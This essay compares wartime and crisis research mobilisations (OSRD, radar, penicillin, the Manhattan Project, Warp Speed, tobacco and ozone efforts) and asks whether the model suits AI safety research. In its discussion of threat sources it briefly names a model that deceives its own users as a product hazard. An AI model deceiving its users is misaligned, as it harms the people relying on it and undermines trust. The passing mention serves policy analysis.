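# How governments have mobilised industry and science against technological risk, and whether the method suits AI safety

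## What counts as a mobilisation, and which cases are compared

Governments have several times responded to an urgent technological danger by bringing rival companies, universities and public laboratories into one effort. The United States did this in the Second World War to develop radar, mass-produce penicillin and build an atomic bomb, and again in 2020 to get vaccines against COVID-19. Other such efforts were less dramatic. In the late 1990s governments and businesses searched the world's software for date errors that would cause failures in 2000, and from 1987 an international treaty moved chemical companies away from compounds that were thinning the ozone layer.

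A mobilisation is a time-limited effort in which a government directs or coordinates firms and researchers toward an urgent goal. Some people now want one for AI safety research, which is work on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting and limiting harm when they do not. The obvious difficulty is that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, hold much of the knowledge the effort would need but also sell the systems that create part of the risk. The companies that made penicillin were in a different position, because they had not caused the infections it treated.

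### Mobilisation and its neighbours

Ordinary research funding leaves the choice of problem largely to scientists. The US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation mostly pay for fundamental work that researchers propose themselves, as Gross and Sampat describe in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (2021). At the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the wartime agency they study, priorities came from military needs, and officials then looked for the people who could meet those needs fastest.

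A regulator limits or taxes what a firm does, such as a factory's emissions, and leaves the firm to work out how to comply. In procurement, the buyer describes the product in advance, which is difficult when nobody yet knows what it will be. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) therefore used contracts that in effect bought research effort rather than a finished device. A government running a mobilisation may well use grants, rules and purchases together, but someone at the centre also keeps a list of the problems, knows who is working on each, and expects to close the office afterwards, as happened with OSRD in 1947.

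The boundary of what counts as a mobilisation is unclear. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws from many parties, checks and ranks them, and passes them to whoever can act. It coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). It therefore counts as a weak form of coordination.

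### Why a crisis changes research policy

The standard economic argument for public research funding goes back to Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962. Half a discovery is worth very little, a firm that pays for research cannot keep all the benefit because others learn from the result, and nobody knows beforehand whether the research will work. Private firms therefore do less research than would be good for everyone, and government should make up the shortfall. In *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, Gross and Sampat (2021) accept this argument but think it is an incomplete guide to an emergency, because it concerns how much research a society does in normal times, with no particular problem to solve and no deadline. They define a crisis as an immediate and extreme threat to life, prosperity or freedom. In *Crisis Innovation* (2022), they write that research policy in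 a crisis should aim to limit losses rather than promote gains.

Those losses can be large enough to change which spending is worthwhile. Gross and Sampat cite an estimate by David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion through 2021, about 90 per cent of a year's national output. Spread evenly over the 22 months from March 2020, that is roughly $700 billion a month. Suppose a second research team, duplicating the first, costs $1 billion and has a one-in-ten chance of ending the crisis a month sooner. Its expected value is $70 billion, so the government should pay for it. In an ordinary year, when finishing a month early might be worth $1 billion, the same team has an expected value of $100 million and is a waste of money. This calculation is crude, because no vaccine could have recovered the whole loss, but it shows why duplicating research can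 be worthwhile in a crisis even when it would be wasteful in ordinary times.

Several policies follow that look extravagant in peacetime. A government may fund parallel approaches, meaning rival technical routes to the same goal, at the same time. Gross and Sampat point to earlier theory in which the right number of simultaneous attempts rises with the value of the result and the harm caused by waiting. The government may also use at-risk production, building factories or stock before anyone knows whether the product works. It will favour applied work over basic science, which should have been done before the crisis. It also needs a coordinator to make sure that any duplication is deliberate. The wartime malaria programme screened thousands of compounds, and OSRD distributed the candidates so that researchers covered the whole field without accidentally repeating one another's work.

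The weak point in the argument is the premise that overshooting is cheap, because it considers only money. In the name of speed, OSRD's medical committee also ran trials of therapies on prisoners, which drew ethical objections even at the time. The premise also holds only if the threat is about as large as it looks and research can do something about it. Gross and Sampat acknowledge that a policy can be efficient when a government adopts it and inefficient in hindsight. Where experts disagree about the size of a threat, as they do with AI, it is harder to justify putting speed above almost everything else.

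### Why firms do too little about harm to others

A factory owner has a reason not to waste labour and steel, because he pays for them, but has no such reason to limit the smoke that settles on the neighbours. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. In *A Tale of Two Market Failures*, Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004) describe a second externality that runs in the opposite direction. A firm that develops new technology bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, because rivals learn from it and customers get some of the value. Markets therefore produce too much pollution and too little invention. Both problems affect technology for reducing pollution, which Jaffe and colleagues call "doubly underprovided". They note that firms sometimes overspend on research to take profits from each other, but the evidence they cite suggests that the spillovers to rivals and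 customers are the larger effect.

An example with made-up numbers shows how the two failures combine. Two rival firms sell a product that sometimes injures bystanders. A research project costing $6 million would save each firm $4 million in recalls and lawsuits and save bystanders $10 million, for a total benefit of $18 million. But a firm that paid for the project alone would lose $2 million, while a firm whose rival paid would save $4 million at no cost, so each does better by waiting, whatever the other does. If they split the cost equally, each would gain $1 million, which is the case for cooperation. But even cooperating firms would turn down the project if it cost $9 million, because together they would save only $8 million and would receive none of the bystanders' $10 million benefit.

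AI fits this pattern fairly well, at least in theory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, when someone uses a model to make intimate images of a person without consent, the harm falls on the victim. Safety research also requires large upfront spending, and its results leak to competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives these as reasons to "strongly suspect" an undersupply of exploratory safety work, though this is an inference from the economics, not a measured shortfall.

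Competition does not always reduce safety, either. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally leads the companies selling those products to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The language model's provider may invest too little, because it isn't fully paid for the value its safety work creates further down the chain. If this result holds in the real industry, the firms that invest too little are the ones a mobilisation would most need.

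*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) stresses that competitors hesitate to work together on safety even when they all agree that a measure would help. The free-rider problem in the example is one reason. Another is that a company that holds back a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. Sharing what it has learned about a danger can also mean revealing how its product works. And lawyers worry about competition law whenever rivals meet to discuss what they will sell and when, so joint efforts often need antitrust protection, which is legal cover for cooperation that the law might otherwise forbid. A government can ease all of these difficulties by paying for the safety work, binding every company to the same terms and providing antitrust protection.

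### External threats and product hazards

A government can't so easily make firms want to find the answer. An external threat, such as an enemy or a virus, comes from outside the participating firms, while a product hazard comes from what they make and sell. With an external threat, public money mostly has to make up for the benefits that a firm can't capture, and once it does, the firm's interests roughly match the public's. With a product hazard, the firm may lose from a correct result, and a larger research budget can end up funding more of the wrong research.

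In 1943, trials on wounded American soldiers were showing that penicillin worked, and the armed forces wanted a large supply in time for the invasion of France. Any company that learned to make the drug in bulk would gain a place in a new industry, so progress in the laboratory served both the army and the company's shareholders. Pfizer had worked only in food products until penicillin took it into pharmaceuticals; its skill with moulds, as *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* recounts, came from making citric acid. More than twenty companies joined in, according to *Alexander Fleming*, a biographical article. The government also in effect compelled companies to license their penicillin patents to it, according to *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO*, and an agreement after the war divided the patent rights among the participating firms.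 *Rethinking Antibiotic Research and Development* (Quinn, 2013) contrasts the programme with present-day efforts to draw companies into antibiotics by commercial means.

Cigarette companies were less fortunate ten years later. By late 1953 researchers had tied smoking to the rise in lung cancer, and each sound study that confirmed the link threatened sales. *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (Brandt, 2012) describes the industry's response as sophisticated public relations meant to undermine the emerging science. In 1954 the heads of the largest US tobacco companies and the public relations executive John W. Hill set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that Hill had persuaded them to fund science and use it to sow doubt, rather than shun it. The committee superficially resembled a wartime research effort,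 because competitors had pooled their money and hired scientists to study an urgent question of public health. The National Cancer Institute later invited the manufacturers to help plan a less hazardous cigarette. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the institute reasoned that the companies wanted safer products, knew things about cigarettes that it did not, and would have to carry out whatever the group decided.

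The source of a danger only partly determines who gains from removing it. Some makers of ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, could sell the substitutes. It also matters who the customer is. Mowery, Nelson and Martin, in *Technology policy and global warming*, reject the atomic bomb and the moon landing as models for climate policy because the US government was effectively the sole customer for both. Technology against global warming has to win over millions of private buyers and displace industries that will resist. COVID-19 was an external threat, yet hospitals, schools and employers all needed different things from the research. AI risks also differ in their source. For an American developer, a hostile government's AI system is an external threat, a model that deceives its own users is a product hazard, and a criminal misusing the developer's model is some of each.

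### The cases

| Effort | Dates | Threat | Coordinating body | Who bought the result | Did the firms gain from success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US wartime research | 1940–47 | External: enemy weapons | OSRD | Armed forces | Gained contracts and often patents |
| Penicillin | 1941–45 | External: infection | OSRD and War Production Board | Armed forces first | Gained a new market |
| COVID-19 vaccines (Operation Warp Speed) | 2020–21 | External: virus | US health and defence departments | US government | Gained sales |
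| Year 2000 repairs | Mainly 1996–2000 | Product hazard: date faults in software | National bodies, such as a US presidential council | Organisations using the software | Mixed: users paid but stayed in business |
| Ozone treaty (Montreal Protocol) | From 1987 | Product hazard: chemicals in coolants and sprays | Treaty members and expert panels | Makers of refrigerators, foams and sprays | Mixed: lost a product, some sold substitutes |
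| Car exhaust research | 1950s–1969 | Product hazard: smog | Carmakers' trade association | Car buyers | Lost: extra cost, few extra sales |
| Cigarette research | From 1954 | Product hazard: cancer | Tobacco Industry Research Committee; later a National Cancer Institute group | No buyer for proof of harm | Lost |
| Nuclear power promotion and safety | 1946–75 | Product hazard: reactor accidents | US Atomic Energy Commission | Electricity companies | Mixed: safety findings raised costs |
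| Nuclear plant inspection | From 1979 | Product hazard: reactor accidents | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Plant operators, through dues | Gained: one accident hurts every operator |
| Vehicle pollution studies | From 1980 | Product hazard: exhaust | Health Effects Institute | US government and carmakers | Mixed: findings could go either way |
| UK Frontier AI Taskforce | 2023 | Mainly product hazard: AI models | UK government | UK government | Mixed |
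| Gold Eagle | From 2026 | Mixed: attackers using software flaws | White House and several agencies | No purchase; software makers fix flaws | Mixed |

Under a strict definition, some of the product-hazard cases are not mobilisations. The tobacco companies set up their committee without a government leading it, nuclear operators founded their own inspectorate, and the Atomic Energy Commission was a permanent agency. The table includes these cases because a list of only full mobilisations would consist largely of wars and epidemics, and would leave out the situation most like that of AI companies. In each case, firms, or firms and a government, worked on a technological danger through a common body, and the record is good enough to see who paid and who stood to gain.

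Fame is a poor guide to which precedents matter. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, found somebody calling for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, for purposes from fusion power to nutritional supplements. Hardly anyone calls for another War on Cancer. That campaign looks like a failure because cancer still kills a great many people, even though doctors can now treat many cancers and researchers learned a great deal from the effort. The American energy research drives of the 1970s have also lost prominence, and Stine (2009) notes in *The Manhattan project, the Apollo program, and federal energy technology R&D programs* that observers generally rate them below the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Mowery and colleagues show that the US energy department's research obligations peaked above $10 billion around 1980 and dropped below $4 billion in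 the late 1990s, in constant 1992 dollars.

Studying mainly the famous successes weakens the inferences people draw. Even if every famous success used parallel approaches, that would be weak evidence that parallel approaches cause success unless we also knew how many failures used them, and few people have studied the failures as precedents. Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, complain that people debate new research programmes with little awareness of any government precedent except Manhattan and Apollo. Gross and Sampat, who know the wartime record about as well as anyone, list as open questions whether any crisis programmes have failed and what we could learn from them.

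Mobilisations remembered as successes also included failures, so their success rate is more ordinary when counted project by project. OSRD's costly attempt to synthesise penicillin did not succeed during the war, and chloroquine, the main product of its malaria research, arrived too late for the troops. Operation Warp Speed delivered vaccines, but there was no equivalent for diagnostic tests, treatments or school safety, as Gross and Sampat (2023) point out in *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects*.

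The bias is probably reversed for product hazards. Scandals lead to lawsuits that force companies to hand over internal papers, which historians then draw on, whereas an industry that quietly fixes its product leaves fewer records. Comparing the most celebrated war projects with the most notorious corporate cover-ups would therefore exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of danger. The table includes the ozone treaty and the nuclear operators' inspectorate partly to correct for this.

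## The wartime science agency and the research contract

When German armies broke through France in the spring of 1940, the United States was still at peace, and its government paid for very little outside research except in agriculture. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research foundation, expected war and thought the armed forces lacked the weapons for it. On 12 June he took President Roosevelt a one-page proposal to put civilian scientists to work on military problems. Karl Compton, the president of MIT, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, backed him, as did Frank Jewett, who led both Bell Labs and the National Academy of Sciences. Roosevelt agreed and on 27 June created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), with Bush as chairman (Gross and Sampat, 2022, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*).

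The committee began with eight members, no other staff and money from the President's discretionary budget. At its first meeting, on 2 July, it decided to pay universities and companies to do research instead of doing the work itself. Earlier plans for large-scale government support of science had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and taxpayers wanted accountability, and only the approach of war broke the deadlock.

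NDRC awarded more than 200 contracts in its first year, but it had to leave the development of its devices to the military and had no responsibility for medicine. The medical gap was serious because disease had killed more American servicemen than wounds had in nearly every earlier war. In June 1941 Roosevelt therefore created OSRD, with Bush in charge. NDRC became its weapons branch, alongside a new Committee on Medical Research, and Congress now appropriated the money.

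Spending rose from $6.2 million in the first year to $142.5 million in 1942–43, and totalled more than $536 million by mid-1946, or over $9 billion in 2022 prices. The agency stayed fairly small because contractors did the research. At its peak it had 850 full-time paid employees and about 1,500 people in all. Gross and Sampat put the number of contracts at over 2,500, but later counted 2,254 in the archives.

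### From a problem to a weapon

If naval officers complained, for example, that they could not find submarines on the surface at night, one of NDRC's sections, a small group of civilian specialists, would discuss the problem with them and write a proposal. It would give a plan, possible contractors, the likely cost and the time needed. Ideas could also come from the scientists or an Allied government. The full committee voted on proposals every week and sent them to Bush for a final decision. If the matter was urgent, the section could go straight to Bush, who could authorise the work immediately.

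To find a contractor, the section consulted a register of laboratories, their staff and their current research, which employees called "the Bible". NDRC had started compiling it in the summer of 1940 by surveying universities. The section favoured contractors that could start with the fewest new people, buildings and machines, and gave little weight to cost or to spreading the money around the country. After Pearl Harbor, NDRC surveyed industrial laboratories too, partly because it hoped that a company that developed a device could later manufacture it.

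Review could take as little as a week. OSRD then sent the contractor a letter of intent, and work nearly always began on the basis of that letter, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. The contract usually ran for a short period, such as six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend it if the work was going well. This let the agency easily drop a project that was going badly, without making a good project wait for a new competition.

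A liaison officer from the Army or Navy followed the research and helped arrange trials. Once a device was ready for testing, OSRD's Engineering and Transition Office looked for a manufacturer to make a trial batch, which might be a single radar set or several thousand rockets. The trials took place in the field, sometimes in battle, and at first they often went wrong. Military testers made up their own tests, misused the equipment or drew the wrong conclusions. OSRD started sending scientists to the trials, and they later trained operators and discouraged troops from using a device for jobs it could not do. If the trials succeeded, the armed services ordered the device in quantity.

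In medical research, by contrast, laboratories sent in their own proposals. More than thirty expert committees of the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences, gave each proposal a letter grade, and the Committee on Medical Research usually followed their advice. The expert committees had existed for a year before the money arrived, and National Academies Press' *The Postwar Organization of Science* describes the Council's medical division as the foundation of the medical programme. Bush had not wanted to take on medical research. He later remarked that medical men "tend to have more feuds than the rest of the population", and he agreed only after Roosevelt promised to back him in disputes with other agencies. The medical programme's budget was about a tenth of NDRC's.

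### What the contract bought

OSRD was buying research effort, so its contract named a problem, and the contractor promised to investigate it and deliver a final report by a certain date. The government agreed the objective but left the choice of method to the researchers, which Bush called "giving a man his head". One historian quoted by Gross and Sampat described the arrangement as "part contract and part grant".

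That freedom carried little risk for OSRD. If a radar researcher chose a poor method, his set would fail in front of the officers who needed it, and neither he nor his employer would gain from the failure. If the work had been to find faults in the employer's own product, a poor method might have benefited the employer, and no user in the field would have exposed it. OSRD seldom faced that problem, because the threat was external and the customer tested everything.

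The contracts also paid overheads, which are shared costs such as heating, book-keeping and floor space. According to *Indirect Cost Recovery in Research Funding*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the wartime government set these at a flat 50 per cent of direct costs for universities and 100 per cent for firms. A company that spent $100,000 directly on a project would receive $200,000. But the American Institute of Physics's *CRS Report* (1994), which summarises a study by Congress's research service, gives the university rate as up to 50 per cent of salaries and wages only. For a university project with direct costs of $100,000, of which $60,000 was pay, the first rule would add $50,000 and the second at most $30,000.

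Either way the arrangement was crude, but it saved OSRD from auditing every laboratory before work could start. American agencies later replaced it with rates they negotiate with each institution. *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy* (Azoulay, Gross and Sampat, 2025) found that these rates now average 58 per cent at the National Institutes of Health, though in practice the agency pays about 42 per cent.

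### Who owned the inventions

The NDRC's first contracts gave the government sole power to decide whether to patent an invention and who should own it, on the principle that the public should own what it had paid for. Several companies refused to sign them.

Irvin Stewart, OSRD's executive secretary, later set out their reasons, which were not trivial. NDRC wanted companies to take their best people off their own work and lend them to the government at cost. The government's problem was often close to a company's existing work, so its staff might have made the same invention a few years later anyway. For example, a radio manufacturer might have spent ten years and $1 million developing a transmitter, then accepted $20,000 from NDRC to adapt it for aircraft. Under the first clause, the government could take the patent on the adapted version, license it to the manufacturer's competitors and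 refuse the manufacturer a licence.

After long negotiations NDRC offered a second clause, which people called the "long form" because of its length. The original became the "short form".

| | Short form | Long form |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to seek a patent | Government | Contractor, which must report every invention |
| Who normally owns the patent | Government | Contractor |
| What the other side receives | Whatever rights the government grants, case by case | A free and irrevocable government licence for defence uses |
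| If the contractor does not want a patent | The government decides anyway | The government may apply, and the contractor gets a free, non-exclusive licence |
| Typical use | Large university laboratories, medical research | Industrial companies |

The long form met the armed forces' needs because they could have the invention made for them without paying royalties, while the company kept the civilian market. NDRC had tried and failed to get a licence covering all government uses, so public money could produce a patent that other parts of the government would have to pay to use.

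OSRD kept the short form where it had supplied much of the equipment, staff and training, as at the big university laboratories. The clause was also less severe in practice than its wording suggested. The patent history of the Manhattan District (1946), the Army organisation that built the atomic bomb, records that officials could let a contractor keep rights in an invention that grew out of its existing know-how. But the government wanted more control when the stakes were higher. In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt ordered officials to secure as much control of atomic energy as they could through patents, and they began renegotiating the long-form atomic contracts to the short form, retroactively. They had still not finished in December 1946, and Du Pont and General Electric obtained exceptions to the standard clauses.

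In these disputes, an external threat was not enough to make every company hand over the commercial value of its expertise, even though none stood to gain from an enemy victory. The government gave way on ownership and lost little that it needed for the war.

### The radar laboratory

Radar detects distant ships and aircraft by sending out radio waves and picking up the reflections. In 1940 scientists understood the principle well, but equipment at the very high frequencies that would give a sharper picture was too weak to be useful. That autumn a British mission under Sir Henry Tizard took blueprints, data and prototypes to the United States to exchange for American ones. The mission brought the cavity magnetron, which removed the main obstacle by generating powerful microwaves.

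NDRC set up a laboratory at MIT to exploit it and called it the Radiation Laboratory, a deliberately misleading name. MIT had a few scientists with microwave experience and could attract more. It was also near the sea and an airport, which the researchers needed for tests. Work began on 10 November 1940 with about twenty scientists, several months before NDRC and MIT had settled a contract. By January they were testing sets on the roofs of university buildings, and in February the Army asked them for experimental sets for its aircraft. The laboratory eventually employed about 4,000 people and contributed to more than 100 different radar systems.

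When someone suggested that the laboratory had grown too large and that NDRC should divide the work among several universities, the committee refused because it thought this would reduce efficiency and complicate security. A change to a radar set's transmitter may force changes to its aerial and receiver, so the people working on each part need to talk constantly. Work on jamming enemy radar was easier to separate, and it moved to a laboratory at Harvard that grew to about 800 staff.

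The researchers had expected to give manufacturers a working model and leave the rest to them, but this failed because few companies had the skills or spare capacity, and hundreds of subcontractors had to learn to make unfamiliar parts. Companies instead sent engineers to the laboratory to study a device and prepare drawings, and the two sides built and tested prototypes before anyone set up a production line. In the last years of the war, a manufacturer's engineers often joined a project at the start, and the laboratory's scientists stayed with it through the design of the factory process.

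MIT received $106.8 million from OSRD, 94 per cent of it for radar. By 1945 the armed forces had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar, about thirty times what MIT had received for it. The research was a small part of the effort, and military orders on this scale made it far easier to persuade companies to cooperate.

### Concentration and rivalry

MIT received about 23 per cent of all OSRD spending, and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), which worked on rockets, received nearly 17 per cent. The ten largest company contractors together received 12.5 per cent. OSRD therefore mobilised mainly universities for research, although companies earned much larger sums from production.

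Nearly half the money went to MIT, Caltech and Harvard. In the 2020 working-paper version of *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat point out that all three had people in OSRD's leadership. Compton ran MIT, Conant ran Harvard, and Richard Tolman of Caltech sat on the committee from the beginning. Bush had been vice-president of MIT, and Gross and Sampat acknowledge that such ties may have helped to bring the radar laboratory there. OSRD's leaders expected to be criticised for this but decided that speed mattered more.

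Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, objected that big business and a handful of universities were getting most of the money, that many contractors could keep the patents, and that OSRD was neglecting small firms, independent inventors and less famous universities. He thought this was unfair and slowed the war effort. Nobody can test whether it slowed the war effort, because there was no second OSRD that spread its money more widely. But in several cases the people who chose the contractors also ran them, and the agency relied on their integrity and the pressure of war to keep the choices honest.

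OSRD also had rivals inside the government. The Naval Research Laboratory, which had done some of the country's earliest work on radio detection, saw NDRC as a competitor. Bush had expected such jealousy, and his proposal had promised to supplement the work of the armed services without replacing it. When the laboratory resisted, he won support from other naval offices instead. Within OSRD, two divisions both claimed responsibility for using radar to aim guns. The agency settled one such dispute with a joint venture and another with an order from Bush. It never fully solved the problem of military liaison officers who moved to other posts just as they had come to understand a project.

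Wartime research could also succeed without a single civilian agency. Baxter (1968), in *Scientists Against Time*, contrasts OSRD with the British organisation, which was split into many groups and depended heavily on military money, but adds that the British made it work. The magnetron, for example, came from Britain.

### Closing the agency, and who wrote its history

Before the war ended, senior officials were arguing about what should follow OSRD. Kilgore wanted a peacetime agency that would direct research towards social and economic problems and keep the resulting patents in public ownership. Bush answered in 1945 with *Science, The Endless Frontier*, a report to the President that asked for public funding of basic science under scientists' control. He warned against carrying wartime methods into peacetime. Congress did not create the National Science Foundation until 1950, and by then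 the Office of Naval Research, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health had taken over many of OSRD's remaining contracts. OSRD had closed on 31 December 1947, according to the encyclopaedia article *Office of Scientific Research and Development*.

Much of what historians know about the agency's inner workings comes from people with a stake in its reputation. Stewart wrote the administrative history, Baxter was the agency's official historian, and Bush and Conant published their own recollections. Gross and Sampat rely on all of these accounts but advise caution, because the writers' views about post-war science policy may have influenced what they wrote. Bush, for instance, is the source of the claim that the best projects came from the sections, and much of the praise for the flexible contract comes from Stewart. Both may well be right, but the contracts, budgets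 and patents are better evidence because officials compiled them for other purposes.

### The effect on American invention

In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat used those records to measure how OSRD affected invention after the war. They traced 3,137 patented inventions that it had funded and matched them with all US patents by county and field of technology. A "cluster" is one field in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT and Harvard are. For each cluster they calculated an "OSRD rate", the share of its patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. For Middlesex communications it was 45.5 per cent.

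The obvious difficulty is that OSRD chose strong places, which might have pulled ahead in any case. Gross and Sampat therefore compared changes over time instead of levels, for every year from 1930 to 1970. In simplified form their equation is:

ln(patents in year t) = βₜ × ln(OSRD rate) + cluster effect + year effect + error

The logarithms make the comparison proportional. The cluster effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes changes that affected the whole country. βₜ shows how far clusters with a higher OSRD rate had moved ahead by a given year. It stayed flat before 1940, when it would have been climbing if OSRD had simply picked places that were already on the rise. It jumped during the war, dropped back when the contracts ended, and then rose for the next two decades.

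Gross and Sampat report that a doubling of the OSRD rate was associated with 20 per cent more patents by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD funding. Middlesex is an extreme case. Its communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their prewar level, and by 1965 had risen to more than ten times that level.

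The effect was about as large in clusters where the government funded few post-war inventions as in those where it funded many. This suggests that Cold War defence spending does not explain it, although much of that spending went to the same places. Companies moved into these clusters from elsewhere, and new ones started up, apparently because skilled people and useful knowledge were already there. The effect did not come mainly from OSRD's own contractors or from patents that cited OSRD inventions. It was roughly twice as large in places with a leading university.

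Nearly all of the gain occurred in the 5 per cent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s. Patenting also fell in some lightly funded clusters after the war, so part of the gain may be work that simply moved. Kilgore's worry about concentration looks justified on this evidence. Sampat makes a similar point in an interview for the American Economic Association, *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), and advises care in generalising from such an exceptional event. The method has another limit for anyone who wants to copy OSRD. It compares places that received more support with places that received less, so it cannot separate the effect of the contracts and the weekly votes from the effect of a very large amount of money.

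To see whether the country as a whole invented more, Gross and Sampat compared American patents with British and French ones. In the fields OSRD funded most heavily, patenting grew over 50 per cent more in the United States after the war than it did abroad. Among patents filed in the United States, the gap between American and foreign inventors was nearly 80 per cent. The comparison accounts for a general post-war slump in Britain or France, but if the war had damaged electronics there more than other industries, that would also show up as an OSRD effect.

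## Backing several approaches at once and building factories early

The radar laboratory could improve one design after another because its scientists already knew that radar worked. The Americans who wanted an atomic bomb in 1942, or a vaccine against a new virus in 2020, did not know which method would succeed and had no time to try them in turn. In both cases the government spent money to save time, by funding several methods at once and starting production before it knew which would work.

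### How many routes to fund

Suppose that each of n routes has a probability p of working, and that the routes are independent, so one route's failure makes no difference to the others. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one works is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each route independently has a 30 per cent chance of success, four routes give a 76 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and six give 88 per cent. Each extra route helps less than the one before, so the second adds 21 percentage points and the sixth adds only 5.

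Real routes are seldom independent. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a shared problem that would make them all fail, such as a mistake in a theory they all rely on. If each route still has a 30 per cent chance of success overall, its chance when the shared problem is absent must be 37.5 per cent, because 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. The chance that at least one of n routes succeeds is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.625^n).

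| Number of routes | Chance of success if independent | Chance of success with a 20 per cent shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 49% |
| 4 | 76% | 68% |
| 6 | 88% | 75% |
| 10 | 97% | 79% |

With the shared risk, adding more routes cannot raise the chance of success above 80 per cent. A government already backing several similar routes may therefore gain more from adding one that could survive their common problem, even if that route looks less promising on its own.

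Parallel approaches can also interfere with each other. During the war, the War Production Board urged companies to build plants that grew penicillin from mould, while OSRD backed chemists trying to synthesise it. If the chemists succeeded, the mould plants could become worthless. Gross and Sampat report an allegation that this risk slowed investment in the plants.

### When to build early

Let C be the cost of a factory, m the number of months saved by building it before the test results arrive, and L the loss that the product would prevent each month. If the product works, building early saves m × L, and the factory is no extra expense because someone would have had to build it anyway. If the product fails, the government loses C. Building early therefore pays when:

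p × m × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose a government can save six months by building a $500 million factory before it knows whether a product works. The product has a 30 per cent chance of working, and each month of delay costs $1 billion. The expected gain from building early is $1.8 billion and the expected waste is $350 million, so the government should build. If each month of delay cost only $20 million, the expected gain would be $36 million and it would be better to wait.

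A government can use the same rule to decide how many factories to build for rival products, if one working factory is enough. For each additional factory, p becomes the chance that its product works and none of the earlier ones does. In the example, that chance is about 10 per cent for the fourth factory, which has an expected gain of $617 million and an expected waste of $449 million. For the fifth, the chance is about 7 per cent and the expected waste is slightly larger than the expected gain, so the government should stop at four.

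The number of months saved by building early is hard to predict, because engineers may build the wrong thing and lose some of the time they hoped to gain.

### The race for bomb material

An atomic bomb needs material whose atoms split in a rapid chain reaction. One candidate was uranium-235, which makes up only about one part in 140 of natural uranium. It is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it means exploiting a tiny difference in weight. The other candidate was plutonium, which forms when uranium absorbs neutrons inside a nuclear reactor, then called a "pile".

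| Route | How it worked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Spinning uranium gas to separate heavier from lighter atoms | Cancelled in November 1942 after repeated breakdowns |
| Gaseous diffusion | Pushing uranium gas through a barrier with millions of tiny holes per square inch | Full-scale plant (K-25), begun without a usable barrier |
| Electromagnetic separation | Bending beams of uranium with magnets so that the two kinds landed in different places | Full-scale plant (Y-12), months late |
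| Graphite pile | Making plutonium in a reactor built of graphite and uranium | Full-scale plant at Hanford, Washington |
| Heavy-water pile | Making plutonium in a reactor that used a rare form of water | Dropped in 1943 |
| Thermal diffusion | Separating uranium in steam-heated columns | A Navy project that the Army adopted in 1944 |

By May 1942, OSRD's early atomic work had produced several serious candidate methods, but none was clearly the best. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy, recounts that Bush asked the scientific leaders for recommendations regardless of cost. On 23 May they advised him to push every method under consideration towards full production.

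Their later attempts to choose a single method suggest that backing several was wise, because the favourite kept changing. In the autumn the scientific committee considered relying on the electromagnetic method alone, until Conant talked it out of this. Within weeks a review committee under Warren Lewis of MIT ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted that the electromagnetic method could make enough uranium to matter. By 1944 even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, had given up on it.

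General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took command of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. He told scientists that wrong decisions were better than no decisions, and to pursue more than one approach if no design stood out. In November he and his colleagues cancelled the centrifuge and decided to build full-scale plants for the three leading methods, skipping the small pilot plants that manufacturers normally build first.

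On 1 December Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. The works depended on a chain reaction that Enrico Fermi's team first achieved in Chicago the next day, at a power of half a watt. Gross and Sampat note that this experimental pile would have taken 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

Y-12, the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, shows what building early involved. Workers broke ground on 18 February 1943, a month before the engineers settled the design. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed nearly 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind the magnets. When operators started the first unit that autumn, vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted the magnet coils. Groves shut the unit down in December and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The first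 four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

Gosling attributes these troubles to the missing pilot plant. But building one would also have taken time, so Groves may still have saved time overall by skipping it. The gaseous diffusion plant was riskier. Contractors were putting up a building half a mile long before anyone could make a good enough barrier to go inside it.

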